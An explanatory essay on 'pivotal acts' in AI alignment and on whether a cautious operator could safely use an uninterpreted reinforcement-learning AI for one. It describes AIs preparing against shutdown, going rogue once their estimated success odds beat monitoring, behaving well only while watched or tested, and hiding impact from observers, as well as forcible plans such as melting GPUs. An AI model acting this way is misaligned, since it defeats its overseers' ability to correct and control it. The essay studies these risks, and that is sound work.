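# Pivotal acts in AI alignment, and whether an AI trained by reinforcement learning could safely carry one out without being understood

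## What a pivotal act is

In AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of a good long-term future. People who use the term usually picture someone using a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, explained the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

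An AI strong enough to carry out a pivotal act is also strong enough to do enormous harm. The standard way of making strong AI systems relies heavily on training by reward, and it leaves their makers knowing little about what happens inside them. This raises the question of whether an extremely careful operator could train such a system, watch it closely, and get one good act out of it without ever learning where in the system its preferences lie.

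### A deliberately narrow term

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an Arbital article now on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". That timescale excludes nearly all good deeds except those that change whether civilisation survives or what kind of civilisation it becomes. The counterpart is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference a billion years later. His standard example is an AI that improves itself and then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He also gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a pivotal act upsets the gameboard, meaning that it settles a win or drastically raises the probability of one.

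He calls the term "guarded" and deliberately keeps it narrow because he expects people to stretch it. In his example, a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work, a paper he knows he can finish. The researcher could argue that unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link is true, the trucks are only a small influence among many at each one, so almost nothing about the final outcome depends on them. If a chain like that qualifies, nearly everything does, and the money goes to research that universities would have done anyway.

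Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb and that nobody would need it if they could reliably quantify each project's effect on the long-term future.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered events that decided the outcome in either direction, including an AI taking over the universe and killing everyone. This caused confusion because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the answer to a question such as "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" depended on whether the speaker included disasters. An editor of the Arbital article, with Yudkowsky's agreement, then restricted the word to good events. "Existential catastrophe" now covers the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Readers of earlier discussions have to check which sense the writer meant.

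### The oracle and the uploads

The first of Yudkowsky's two main examples is an AI that only proves theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. People choose the theorem beforehand. The AI produces a proof, a simple program checks it, and the operators then throw the proof away and keep only the fact that the theorem is provable. It is hard to see how even a hostile AI could do damage when people learn only that one fact from it, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Mathematics would advance, and alignment research uses mathematics, but this would again be one contribution to a big pool. Yudkowsky allows that a reader might think of some extremely clever use.

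Arbital's list of events that are not pivotal includes a related example that has since happened: a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is a huge event for mathematics, but the list was right that it isn't pivotal, since anyone who was in a position to build a dangerous AI on 19 November was still in that position on the 22nd.

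In the second example, the AI is what Yudkowsky calls a genie, a system that carries out orders. Its makers have stopped it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can design and build molecular machinery. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use the device to upload fifty researchers, who think 10,000 times faster than normal.

The arithmetic is worth doing. One calendar day gives each researcher 10,000 days of thinking, which is about 27 years. A century takes under four days. Over one calendar year the group puts in 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years. Hiring half a million ordinary researchers would give the same total, but it would be a much worse purchase, since each of them would get only one year in which to have an idea, find the mistake in it and try again. The uploads get ten thousand. (There is a catch for any work that depends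 on the physical world: a one-hour experiment outside the computer would feel like a wait of about fourteen months.)

The uploads have not saved anybody at this point, because they still have to solve the alignment problem and may fail. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal anyway, because the fifty would otherwise have been racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and now they have almost unlimited time to check their work. The genie's contribution was also essential, since there would have been no uploads without it.

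His other candidates include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today, and using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability) from arising, if only temporarily. His list does not include curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. He does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that such a government protects people only while the monitoring works.

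### Dealing from a deck

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate how big a change must be to count as pivotal. Red aces stand for good superintelligences, black aces for bad ones, and the other cards for lesser AI products such as chess programs and voice assistants. Someone deals until an ace turns up or another card permanently stops the dealing.

In a shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of red among the aces. If one ace in ten is red, the chance is 10%, whether the deck has five other cards or five thousand. Adding or removing non-aces, or dealing 1% faster or slower, therefore changes only how long the game lasts. A card that took the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, and this is roughly what the uploaded researchers are supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky would warmly welcome a card that improved even odds by one percentage point, but he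 would not call it pivotal.

A one-point rise in humanity's chance of survival would be worth more than almost anything else a person could do, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny its value. He excludes it because he reserves "pivotal" for acts that change the situation enough that the best strategy afterward is different. He sets no threshold, however, so it is unclear from the article whether raising the odds from 50% to 65% would count.

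The concept is meant to help identify an act large enough to count as pivotal, yet narrow enough that an AI designed to do that and little else would be much safer to build. Yudkowsky remarks that a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but useless for this purpose. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism, he asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives. He adds that solving alignment is not impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

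### How people actually use it

People often use the term more loosely than its definition allows. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates the term's spread to 2020 and 2021 and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. It objects in particular to applying the term to anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. A delay alone does not change the eventual outcome. One reply to the post reasonably adds that a delay can be pivotal when somebody has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay would be pivotal if a second project were sure to succeed given those six years.

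The most common loose sense of "pivotal act" is narrower than the original in one way and wider in another. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes typical use as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that greatly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous systems, for instance by destroying computing hardware. A familiar example is melting the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Andrew Critch, a critic of such plans, writes in *Pivotal act intentions* about acts of the form "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of what people can do. This usage includes force and a single actor in the meaning, while Yudkowsky's requires neither and defines the act by its effect.

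Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (2023) takes that point to an extreme. If eating ten bananas in a minute somehow prevented every misaligned AI, it would be a pivotal act. So would founding a global institution that regulated AI effectively, or writing an article so clear that no reader could build a misaligned AI by accident again. Mayer argues that a pivotal act also need not be sudden or a single action, since anyone can give one name to a long sequence of steps. He also notes that whether a plan is pivotal depends on how the world responds to it, so planners can be wrong about their own plan.

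Some people would rather drop the term "pivotal act". One commenter on Raemon's post objects that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. He points out that engineers usually make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence rather than one decisive intervention. Raemon replies that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than change its meaning. That seems right about the vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety also depends more on layers of defence than on one decisive intervention.

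From here on, "pivotal act" means what Yudkowsky meant by it after his 2021 amendment, an action that decisively secures a good long-term outcome or greatly raises its probability. Forcibly shutting down rival projects is one candidate, but it counts only if it would have that effect.

### What training by reward does

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm changes the numbers inside the system to make behaviour that scored well more likely. This repeats, perhaps millions of times. The score, called the reward, guides these changes, but the algorithm never writes an instruction such as "get this reward" or "do what the trainers meant" into the system.

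An invented agent, small enough to work out by hand, shows why that matters. The agent stands at a junction and turns left or right. A green door lies one way or the other, and the trainers, who want the agent to go to the door, give it a reward of 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise. The whole agent consists of two numbers. One, *d*, is how strongly the door attracts it. The other, *h*, is how strongly it leans to the right out of habit. If *s* is +1 when the door is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, then

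P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* + *d*·*s*))

Suppose the agent starts with *h* = 2 and *d* = 0, so it ignores the door and turns right 88% of the time. The trainers, without noticing, always put the door on the right. Because *s* is then always +1, *h* and *d* have the same effect on what the agent does, and every rewarded turn raises both by the same amount. Eventually *h* reaches 4 and *d* reaches 2, and the agent gets to the door 399 times out of 400.

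Now they move the door to the left. The agent's choice depends on *h* − *d*, which is still 2, so it turns right, away from the door, 88% of the time, just as it would have without any training. A million more episodes of the same kind wouldn't change this, because each adds equally to *h* and *d*. But a single rewarded left turn would raise *d* and lower *h*, cutting the rate of wrong turns to 56% (with the algorithm's step size set to 1). The fault is therefore easy to fix if the trainers already suspect that the door's position is the problem.

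The reward here was correctly given for reaching the door. The agent's preferences, meaning what its choices in fact favour, differed from what was rewarded because training did not distinguish between two explanations of its success. Researchers call this misgeneralization. It is a separate failure from choosing the wrong reward, and the two can even cancel out. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes, crediting the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that a badly chosen reward could by luck leave a system with a goal that people are happy with.

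Greater intelligence does not by itself make an AI do what its makers want. Turner argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a capable AI may know perfectly well what its makers wanted and still not do it, because knowing what people want is different from choosing it. In his view, the failure comes from a powerful search for something else, not from ill will.

### Looking inside, and switching off

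Anyone who could read the junction agent's two numbers would see the problem immediately, because 4 is more than 2. Those numbers, and the computation that uses them, are the agent's internals. Interpretability is research that tries to work out from a system's internals what it represents and what it is aiming at. This is trivial for two labelled numbers, but a large modern network has billions of unlabelled ones, and whatever corresponds to *h* and *d* may be spread across many of them.

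An operator who can't read an AI's internals might hope to rely on the off switch. Turner replies that if a person can think of turning the AI off, an AI smarter than any person can think of it too, and can prepare. It doesn't have to fear death to do so, because being shut down would leave it with less of almost anything its choices favour. A corrigible system would not have this problem, because it accepts correction and shutdown even when its makers built it wrongly. Corrigibility is valuable because it would let people fix their mistakes, but it is difficult to achieve because it has to survive those same mistakes.

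### The acute risk period

LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines its title term as the stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, including by nuclear war. Discussions of pivotal acts usually use the term more narrowly, for the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents this. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that the institute's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives during that time, within this decade.

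A pivotal act is supposed to end the acute risk period. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) explains how this fits into a larger plan by reasoning backwards from a good future. In its view, humanity needs a stable period in which to think without time pressure if it is to choose well. That requires first ending the acute risk period, which will probably take some new technology. The most likely way to get that technology soon enough is to develop it with an AGI that carries out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the capabilities it needs for these tasks, since MIRI expects every extra capability to make alignment harder.

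For this to go well, according to the post, the project needs a lead over its competitors, trustworthy command, tight security and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It also needs what MIRI calls a strong white-boxed understanding of the system. The developers should be able to explain which problems each part of the AI is working on and why the parts are safe in combination, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. The careful operator in the thought experiment may have everything else on MIRI's list but lacks this understanding.

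## The case that someone will have to carry one out

MIRI's plan gives reasons why a project might want to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the stronger claim that somebody will have to, because they saw no other way for humanity to survive the spread of powerful AI. Yudkowsky made this argument in September 2021 in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, that Soares moderated. The log is useful partly because Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree so much.

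### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with an AGI that becomes more dangerous when its owners give it more computing power. Yudkowsky described this as a dial that the owners turn up by running the same program with longer loops on more GPUs, and at some setting the AGI can destroy the world. He expected AI with such a setting to arrive less than five years after AI of roughly human ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had no such dial, which was partly why he doubted that AGI would look like GPT-3. Today's models have a modest one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists many of them at several effort settings. No known setting makes these models able to destroy the world, but Yudkowsky's claim was about systems well beyond them.

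Next, the technology spreads. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to run it at full power. Even this assumes that people have already solved many other social problems. After that period, too many others would have the code, and sooner or later one of them would run it at full power.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose each project has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster by making its AI too powerful. With three projects, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With fifty projects, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even with only three projects, the chance would reach 45% after ten years, so restraint by the leaders delays the danger but does not remove it. Assuming independence may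 overstate the risk, since a near-disaster at one project could frighten the rest into stopping.

Yudkowsky then argued that people can't stop this without AI. If they could, they could do it now, and as far as he could tell no such act existed. One objection is that governments could in principle control the supply of chips by treaty, and MIRI itself has since called for an international halt. But if the premise holds, whoever gets AGI first has to use it in time to keep everyone else from destroying the world. Yudkowsky also denies that a weak AI could do this, so the AI would have to be dangerously strong.

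### Why one task should be easier than everything

The last premise is that an AI with one job is easier to make safe than an AI that runs the world on humanity's behalf. An AI running the world has to be right about everything it affects, including ethical questions that people have never settled. An AI with one job has to do it without killing anyone and then stop, and its makers can keep it away from whole subjects. Yudkowsky guessed that the first workable alignment method would be 98% not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't require, and 2% thinking about one dangerous topic without finding a lethal strategy in it.

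Yudkowsky therefore wanted the least dangerous task that would still be enough. When Ngo suggested having the AI do alignment research faster than humans can, he replied that this was a worse choice than engineering tiny machines. An alignment researcher has to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and Yudkowsky considered both more dangerous.

His public example is to build self-replicating machines that work in the open air and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs. He chose it to show how powerful the act must be and how far outside acceptable politics it would fall. It also lets him tell an outraged listener, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." He does not recommend it, since the machines would have to handle all the complications of the open world, which would take a great deal of alignment work. He said he had in mind an act that would be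 easier to align, but he did not describe it.

That is a weakness in the argument as the public can judge it, because he considers his own example a poor choice.

Ngo questioned how closely ability and danger go together. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do but be much less inclined to pursue goals, because its makers would never have trained it to. For example, an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might become a superb scientist but still lose track of any plan that took a month.

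Yudkowsky agreed that limits like this were sensible tactics but didn't think they would make the problem safe. He compared it to trying to build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The makers can try to get it to refuse blue cars, but learning to drive red cars also gives it the ability to drive blue ones. Both men thought narrowness would help but disagreed about how much.

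### The assumption of a decisive advantage

Soares says his view assumes that early AGI systems will appear in a world where they can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others. One reason he expects this is that the world seems brittle to him, because technologies such as nanotechnology are possible and nobody has defences against them. He also thinks that a shortage of good thinking holds back much of technology, and that an AI could supply that thinking quickly.

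Soares's second reason is the easier one to dispute, because it depends on what limits progress. If the main limit is thinking, an AI that is slightly ahead could soon have weapons or tools that nobody can counter. But if progress depends mainly on experiments, factories and supply chains, the same AI would spend most of its time waiting, and its rivals would catch up.

Many people in the field expect a smoother and slower transition, in which the most capable AI is never far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Soares says he can't picture in any detail how this would go, and he has asked its supporters for concrete stories. Ngo offered part of one. He expected the first systems of this kind to create great wealth and useful science, which would lead the world to take AGI much more seriously, and he hoped they would help solve alignment before anyone built an AI inclined to take over.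 He was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and how long this period would last.

A slow transition would hinder a pivotal act more than it would reduce the danger. If an actor tried to melt everyone's GPUs, rivals would defend their chips with AI nearly as good. But a careless actor's AI might not need to beat those rivals to do terrible harm, because releasing a plague is probably easier than ruling the world.

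### How long the leads are in late 2026

The top AI companies hold only short leads over each other. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days each. These figures understate how long a company can lead, because the next leading model often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days.

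Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a three-point gap is about eleven weeks of progress. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The five-point gain is about four months of progress at the usual pace, but it compares a November model with October ones, so it is better evidence of how fast the frontier is moving than of Anthropic's lead.

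People who use the models also see little difference between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people vote between two models' answers, and in March four companies were within 25 points of each other. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 25-point gap means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time.

The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is longer but still only months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

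In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the leading models by an average of four months since the start of the year. Its method favoured open models by counting one as level with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the estimate to six months. The true gap may be wider, because a separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't practise on.

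Hacking ability shows the same pattern, and it matters more here because it is dangerous in itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two leading open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

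In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it to selected defenders first. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an open-weight Chinese model had strong abilities of the same kind. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

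All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead over open models could be longer. The effect on their leads over each other is harder to judge, since several of them may have such models.

### What a lead of a few months is good for

These numbers support the premise about spread. A company that develops a dangerous ability first and declines to use it can expect others to have it within months, and some of them will publish it. If the gaps stay the same as AI becomes much more capable, Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years looks about right at its lower end and optimistic at its upper end.

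The same numbers are a problem for the plan. Suppose a careful operator needs six months more than a careless one to train, test and use the same AI. Even if the careful operator started with a lead of eleven weeks, a careless rival would be ready about three and a half months sooner. The careful operator would have to rush or persuade the rival to wait.

Persuasion might gain a useful amount of time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If the leading American companies all agreed to pause, they would have roughly that lead. But in Yudkowsky's argument, such an agreement is very hard to reach. If the companies reached one, it would be reasonable to ask whether governments could extend it.

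Current leads don't look decisive either. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and no one thinks the owner of GPT-5.5 could have overpowered a world that had GPT-5. Soares could fairly answer that he never expected a decisive advantage at this level. His claim is about what happens once AI can invent things such as nanotechnology, and benchmark scores from before then can't show whether he is right.

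Faster progress would strengthen his case. Epoch AI's index rose by only 6 points a year for models without the reasoning training introduced in 2024, so a three-month lead meant 1.5 points at that pace and means 3.5 now. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, three months could mean a very large difference in ability. Someone who expects this can accept every figure above and still believe in a decisive advantage, but anyone who expects steady progress should doubt that any single company will be able to carry out a pivotal act by force.

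### Whether a small group may act for everyone

Suppose a company does get such a lead. People often object that a small group should not have so much control over humanity's future. Soares replies that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but none exists and committees tend to perform badly, so the job falls to whoever is there when the danger arrives.

He agrees with the objectors that a small group must not decide what the future is like. He thinks the group should only end the danger of catastrophe, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for people's morals to improve. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place for the next two thousand years, and he thinks it would be just as tragic for any modern society, including his own, to do the same.

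Soares is fairly optimistic about the handover, partly because it would happen during the unhurried period that MIRI's plan aims for. He also expects a team able to align a powerful AI to be unusually competent and sane, and expects such people to tend to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. The alignment researchers he knows already take this for granted.

The distinction answers the fear that a few people will impose their values forever, but it does less to answer objections to the act itself. Melting the world's GPUs would do enormous damage to people who had no say in it, however restrained the group was afterwards. Until the handover, the group would also have more power than anyone else, and nobody could make it keep its promise. Soares's evidence about character concerns researchers, but executives or officials might be the ones giving the orders.

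Leaving the future open also favors some values over others. Someone who cares above all about preventing extreme suffering might want to rule out certain futures permanently, and an open process would keep those futures possible.

The case for acting without a vote depends largely on whether the earlier premises are true. Few people would insist on a vote first if everyone would otherwise die. But a group that is wrong about the danger will have attacked the rest of the world for nothing, and under Soares's plan the group itself would judge whether the danger was real.

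## The case that a cautious operator could succeed without understanding the AI

Suppose the operator is right about the danger, has a long enough lead to be careful, and is someone most people would accept in the role. The operator still has to get the AI to do the job, even though nobody understands the AI.

Yudkowsky complained in November 2021 that plans of this kind sound best when nobody specifies what the AI will be doing. He was talking to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, in a conversation that MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. He said optimists picture an AI handing over recipes for molecular machines when someone asks how powerful it is, and an AI giving a mathematician a hint when someone asks how safe it is. It is therefore better to consider one specific task. This section uses the scanner that turns fifty researchers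 into software, because it comes from Yudkowsky's own example and an operator could try it on small brains before large ones.

### The thought experiment, step by step

1. The operator trains the AI by reward on tasks that people can judge. The AI designs an enzyme for a known job, then a molecular machine that works in a sealed dish, and people test each design and score it. The finished scanner can't be one of these tasks. Reinforcement learning needs some good attempts to reward, and it needs people who survive the bad attempts to do the scoring.
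2. The operator keeps the training narrow. The AI learns chemistry and engineering, and as little as possible about persuasion, computer security or its own design.
3. The trials grow in stages. The AI designs a scanner for a worm with 302 neurons, then one for a mouse, then one for a donated human brain. Each stage begins only after the one before it has gone cleanly.
4. People and programs monitor the AI constantly. They check each action before it takes effect, and they record the activity inside the network even though they can't interpret it.
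5. Any anomaly halts the work until somebody has explained it.
6. Once the AI has delivered the human scanner, the operator shuts it down and never runs it again.

The operator ends up with a scanner and a long record of the AI behaving well, but still doesn't know which outcomes the AI's choices favour or which part of the network is responsible.

Shah and Yudkowsky worked through a scenario in which a system first learns from video games, text, images, computer puzzles and simple robot tasks. People then show it tweets and emails and rate its replies. Yudkowsky called such training "weak-safe" because the AI is too weak to do damage or to fool the people scoring it. In a separate scenario of Shah's, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. They begin with mathematical theorems and factual questions, move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and finally debate the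 next step in a pivotal act.

### What the operator can rely on

Soares asks anyone about to launch an AGI meant to carry out a pivotal act why they believe it will go well. Even a belief held with 50% confidence would be enough to discuss. He sorts the possible answers into three rough groups.

An operator could have three grounds for trusting the AI with the task. The first is output review, in which people have examined what the AI is going to do and are confident enough in the plan that the AI's motives no longer matter. The second is understanding the AI's cognition. People may not know exactly what it will do, but they know how it arrives at its plans and that killing everyone never came up as an option. The third is precedent. The AI has done many similar tasks, people have fixed the problems that came up, and the new task is close enough to the old ones.

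The operator in the thought experiment gives up on understanding the AI's cognition and has to rely on reviewing its output and on precedent. With the scanner, the two would support each other, because engineers would check the design for the human version part by part, knowing that the mouse version, built on the same principles, had worked. People trust many things on these grounds, including medicines that did well in trials but whose action nobody fully understands.

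Soares expects both reviewing the AI's plan and testing the AI in trials to fail for a pivotal act. He doubts that people can evaluate a plan that powerful, and he expects an AI capable of making one to notice when the trials are over. He considers understanding the AI's cognition the least hopeless of the three approaches, but the operator is trying to succeed without it.

### How little the AI has to get right

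The best reason for optimism is that the job demands much less of an AI than good values. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, debated this point with Soares and wrote up the result in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023). Both men agree that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues things like resources and its own survival, and does not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as building and releasing a bioweapon. "Reliably" covers only the situations the AI will actually be in. The AI doesn't have to accept shutdown in every contrived case or know what a good future looks like.

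Karnofsky admits he can't neatly define obviously dangerous actions. For example, making a chemical that is both poisonous and useful may be fine in one situation and alarming in another. But people recognise many dangerous cases when they see them, and an AI trained on their reactions might learn to do the same.

The good behaviour also only has to last as long as the task. Soares has proposed a game for testing intuitions about this, which a commenter quotes under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares describes some way in which the AI starts to misbehave after its training. His opponent answers that a particular situation in training would have removed that flaw. Soares then looks for a subtler flaw, and so on. The opponent can win by pushing the misbehaviour so late that "you can fit in a pivotal act before then". So under Soares's rules, an AI that would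 eventually turn on its makers is good enough if they have finished with it by then. For example, an operator who needs the AI for three weeks could accept one that would develop some alien purpose only after months of reflection.

But shutting down the AI does not shut down what it made. The scanner keeps working, and the fifty researchers would be running on whatever it produced. A flaw in the design could do damage long after the AI was gone. The time limit therefore helps most when the AI's product is simple and people can keep testing it afterwards, and least with something like self-replicating machines.

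### Many preferences would do

The same behaviour can come from different preferences. In his exchange with Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares gives three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible, it might be pursuing what is good without being corrigible, or it might be pursuing something else and have worked out that accepting the correction serves that purpose better than risking a shutdown. Soares offers the list to check that he and Shah mean the same thing by corrigibility, but it also applies to the thought experiment. An operator who only watched might be unable to tell the three AIs apart. All three would still accept the correction, and if their reasons for accepting it lasted until the job was done, all three would deliver the scanner.

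Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, makes a more careful case for tolerating strange preferences. He thinks it quite plausible that today's methods produce AIs with alien motives, and he accepts that letting such an AI reshape the world to suit itself would be disastrous. But he argues that nobody needs to build an AI for that purpose. To be safe, an AI that follows instructions only needs motives that make it turn down the dangerous opportunities to go rogue that it actually gets. He compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs. Carefully altered pictures can fool it in ways that would never fool a person, yet it can still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on pictures unlike those in its training.

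Carlsmith describes an AI's incentives with four quantities. *Satisfaction* is how content it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue. *Inhibition* is how averse it is to the steps that going rogue would take. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid being caught or defeated, and *ambition* is how much it wants the power that success would bring. A simple formula, which is not Carlsmith's, shows how they could fit together. If the AI thinks a rogue attempt would succeed with probability *p*, it makes the attempt only when

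*p* × ambition − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

If, to use invented values, ambition is 10, failure aversion 5, inhibition 1 and satisfaction 4, the AI goes rogue only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10/15, or 67%. An operator whose monitoring keeps that estimate at 30% gets the scanner, although the AI would seize power if it could. If inhibition were 1,000, the AI would not try even if success were certain.

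But if ambition were 1,000 and the other numbers stayed as they were at first, the AI would go rogue whenever its chance of success was above about 1%, and the same monitoring would be useless. The operator can't see the AI's ambition, so they can't tell which of these AIs they have. Carlsmith places his hope mainly in inhibition, and he takes some comfort from how well current models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Even so, he writes that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". If people ever have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.

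People are evidence that ability doesn't always come with a wish to take over. Shah asked Yudkowsky why human scientists don't try to conquer the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky answered that even clever people are not much cleverer than everyone else, so they don't have the option. He added that groups of people with better engineering did take over large parts of the world. That is a fair reply about groups, but it doesn't show that most scientists would want to conquer the world if they could. Shah argued that a person can pursue a scientific question hard without making it the purpose of their whole life, and he saw no proof that an AI couldn't do the same.

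### A training run that might just turn out safe

Karnofsky tried to settle how likely such luck is by describing a deliberately simple training process. Developers train a text-predicting model with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, and he assumes it becomes capable of first-rate alignment research. They then give it perhaps ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one particular researcher, whom Soares and Karnofsky call Alice. A perfect imitation of Alice should be safe, since Alice doesn't do obviously terrible things.

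In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky writes that if this process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, more realistic methods with extra safeguards might do better still, and there would be a realistic possibility that the first powerful systems just turned out safe. If the chance were 10% or less, he thinks people would need a big advance in interpretability, checks and balances, or training methods.

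Soares thinks the bad case is far more likely, and was about 85% confident that the difficulty behind it is real. Original research requires habits such as removing obstacles and keeping options open, and the record of human behaviour is full of these habits. It contains much less that would force an AI to learn real decency. For example, suppose Alice doesn't murder people for their money. She wouldn't do so even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a poor way to do that. A model could therefore predict her behaviour accurately without learning whether she is decent or wants paperclips.

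Karnofsky's argument gives the operator in the thought experiment less support than it first appears to. He deliberately chose a process that uses almost no reinforcement learning. He and Soares agree that pushing an AI toward ever more impressive results by rewarding outcomes would be dangerous. Such an AI would probably learn to avoid whatever *looks* bad to people who can punish it, and would stop avoiding it once they no longer could. The operator could reduce this problem by first training the AI to imitate good engineers and then using reward sparingly. But no engineer can design the scanner, so at some point the AI has to do better than the people it imitates, and rewarding results is the obvious way to achieve that.

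### Yudkowsky's own precautions

In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky lists four ways such an operator might try to make the job safer, none of which requires finding the AI's preferences.

The operator could train the AI to have a low impact. They would reward a good design and subtract points for a wide range of side effects, hoping that the AI would learn to avoid side effects in general and keep doing so as it became more capable. This training can fail in ways that appear only in strong systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that sends out tiny machines to hide its impact from human observers.

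They could also have the AI search less hard than it is able to, which Yudkowsky calls mild optimisation. Some systems choose what to do by searching through many possible sequences of actions, and by default they keep looking for a better one until they run out of computing power. If the scanner has to record 99% of the connections in a brain, for instance, the search could end at the first design that does so, before reaching one that records 99.9999% by taking over every laboratory on Earth.

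A third precaution is to show the AI many labelled examples of people giving simple, safe instructions and of those instructions being carried out properly. The operator would hope that the AI kept following instructions safely when the work became too dangerous for people to inspect and label.

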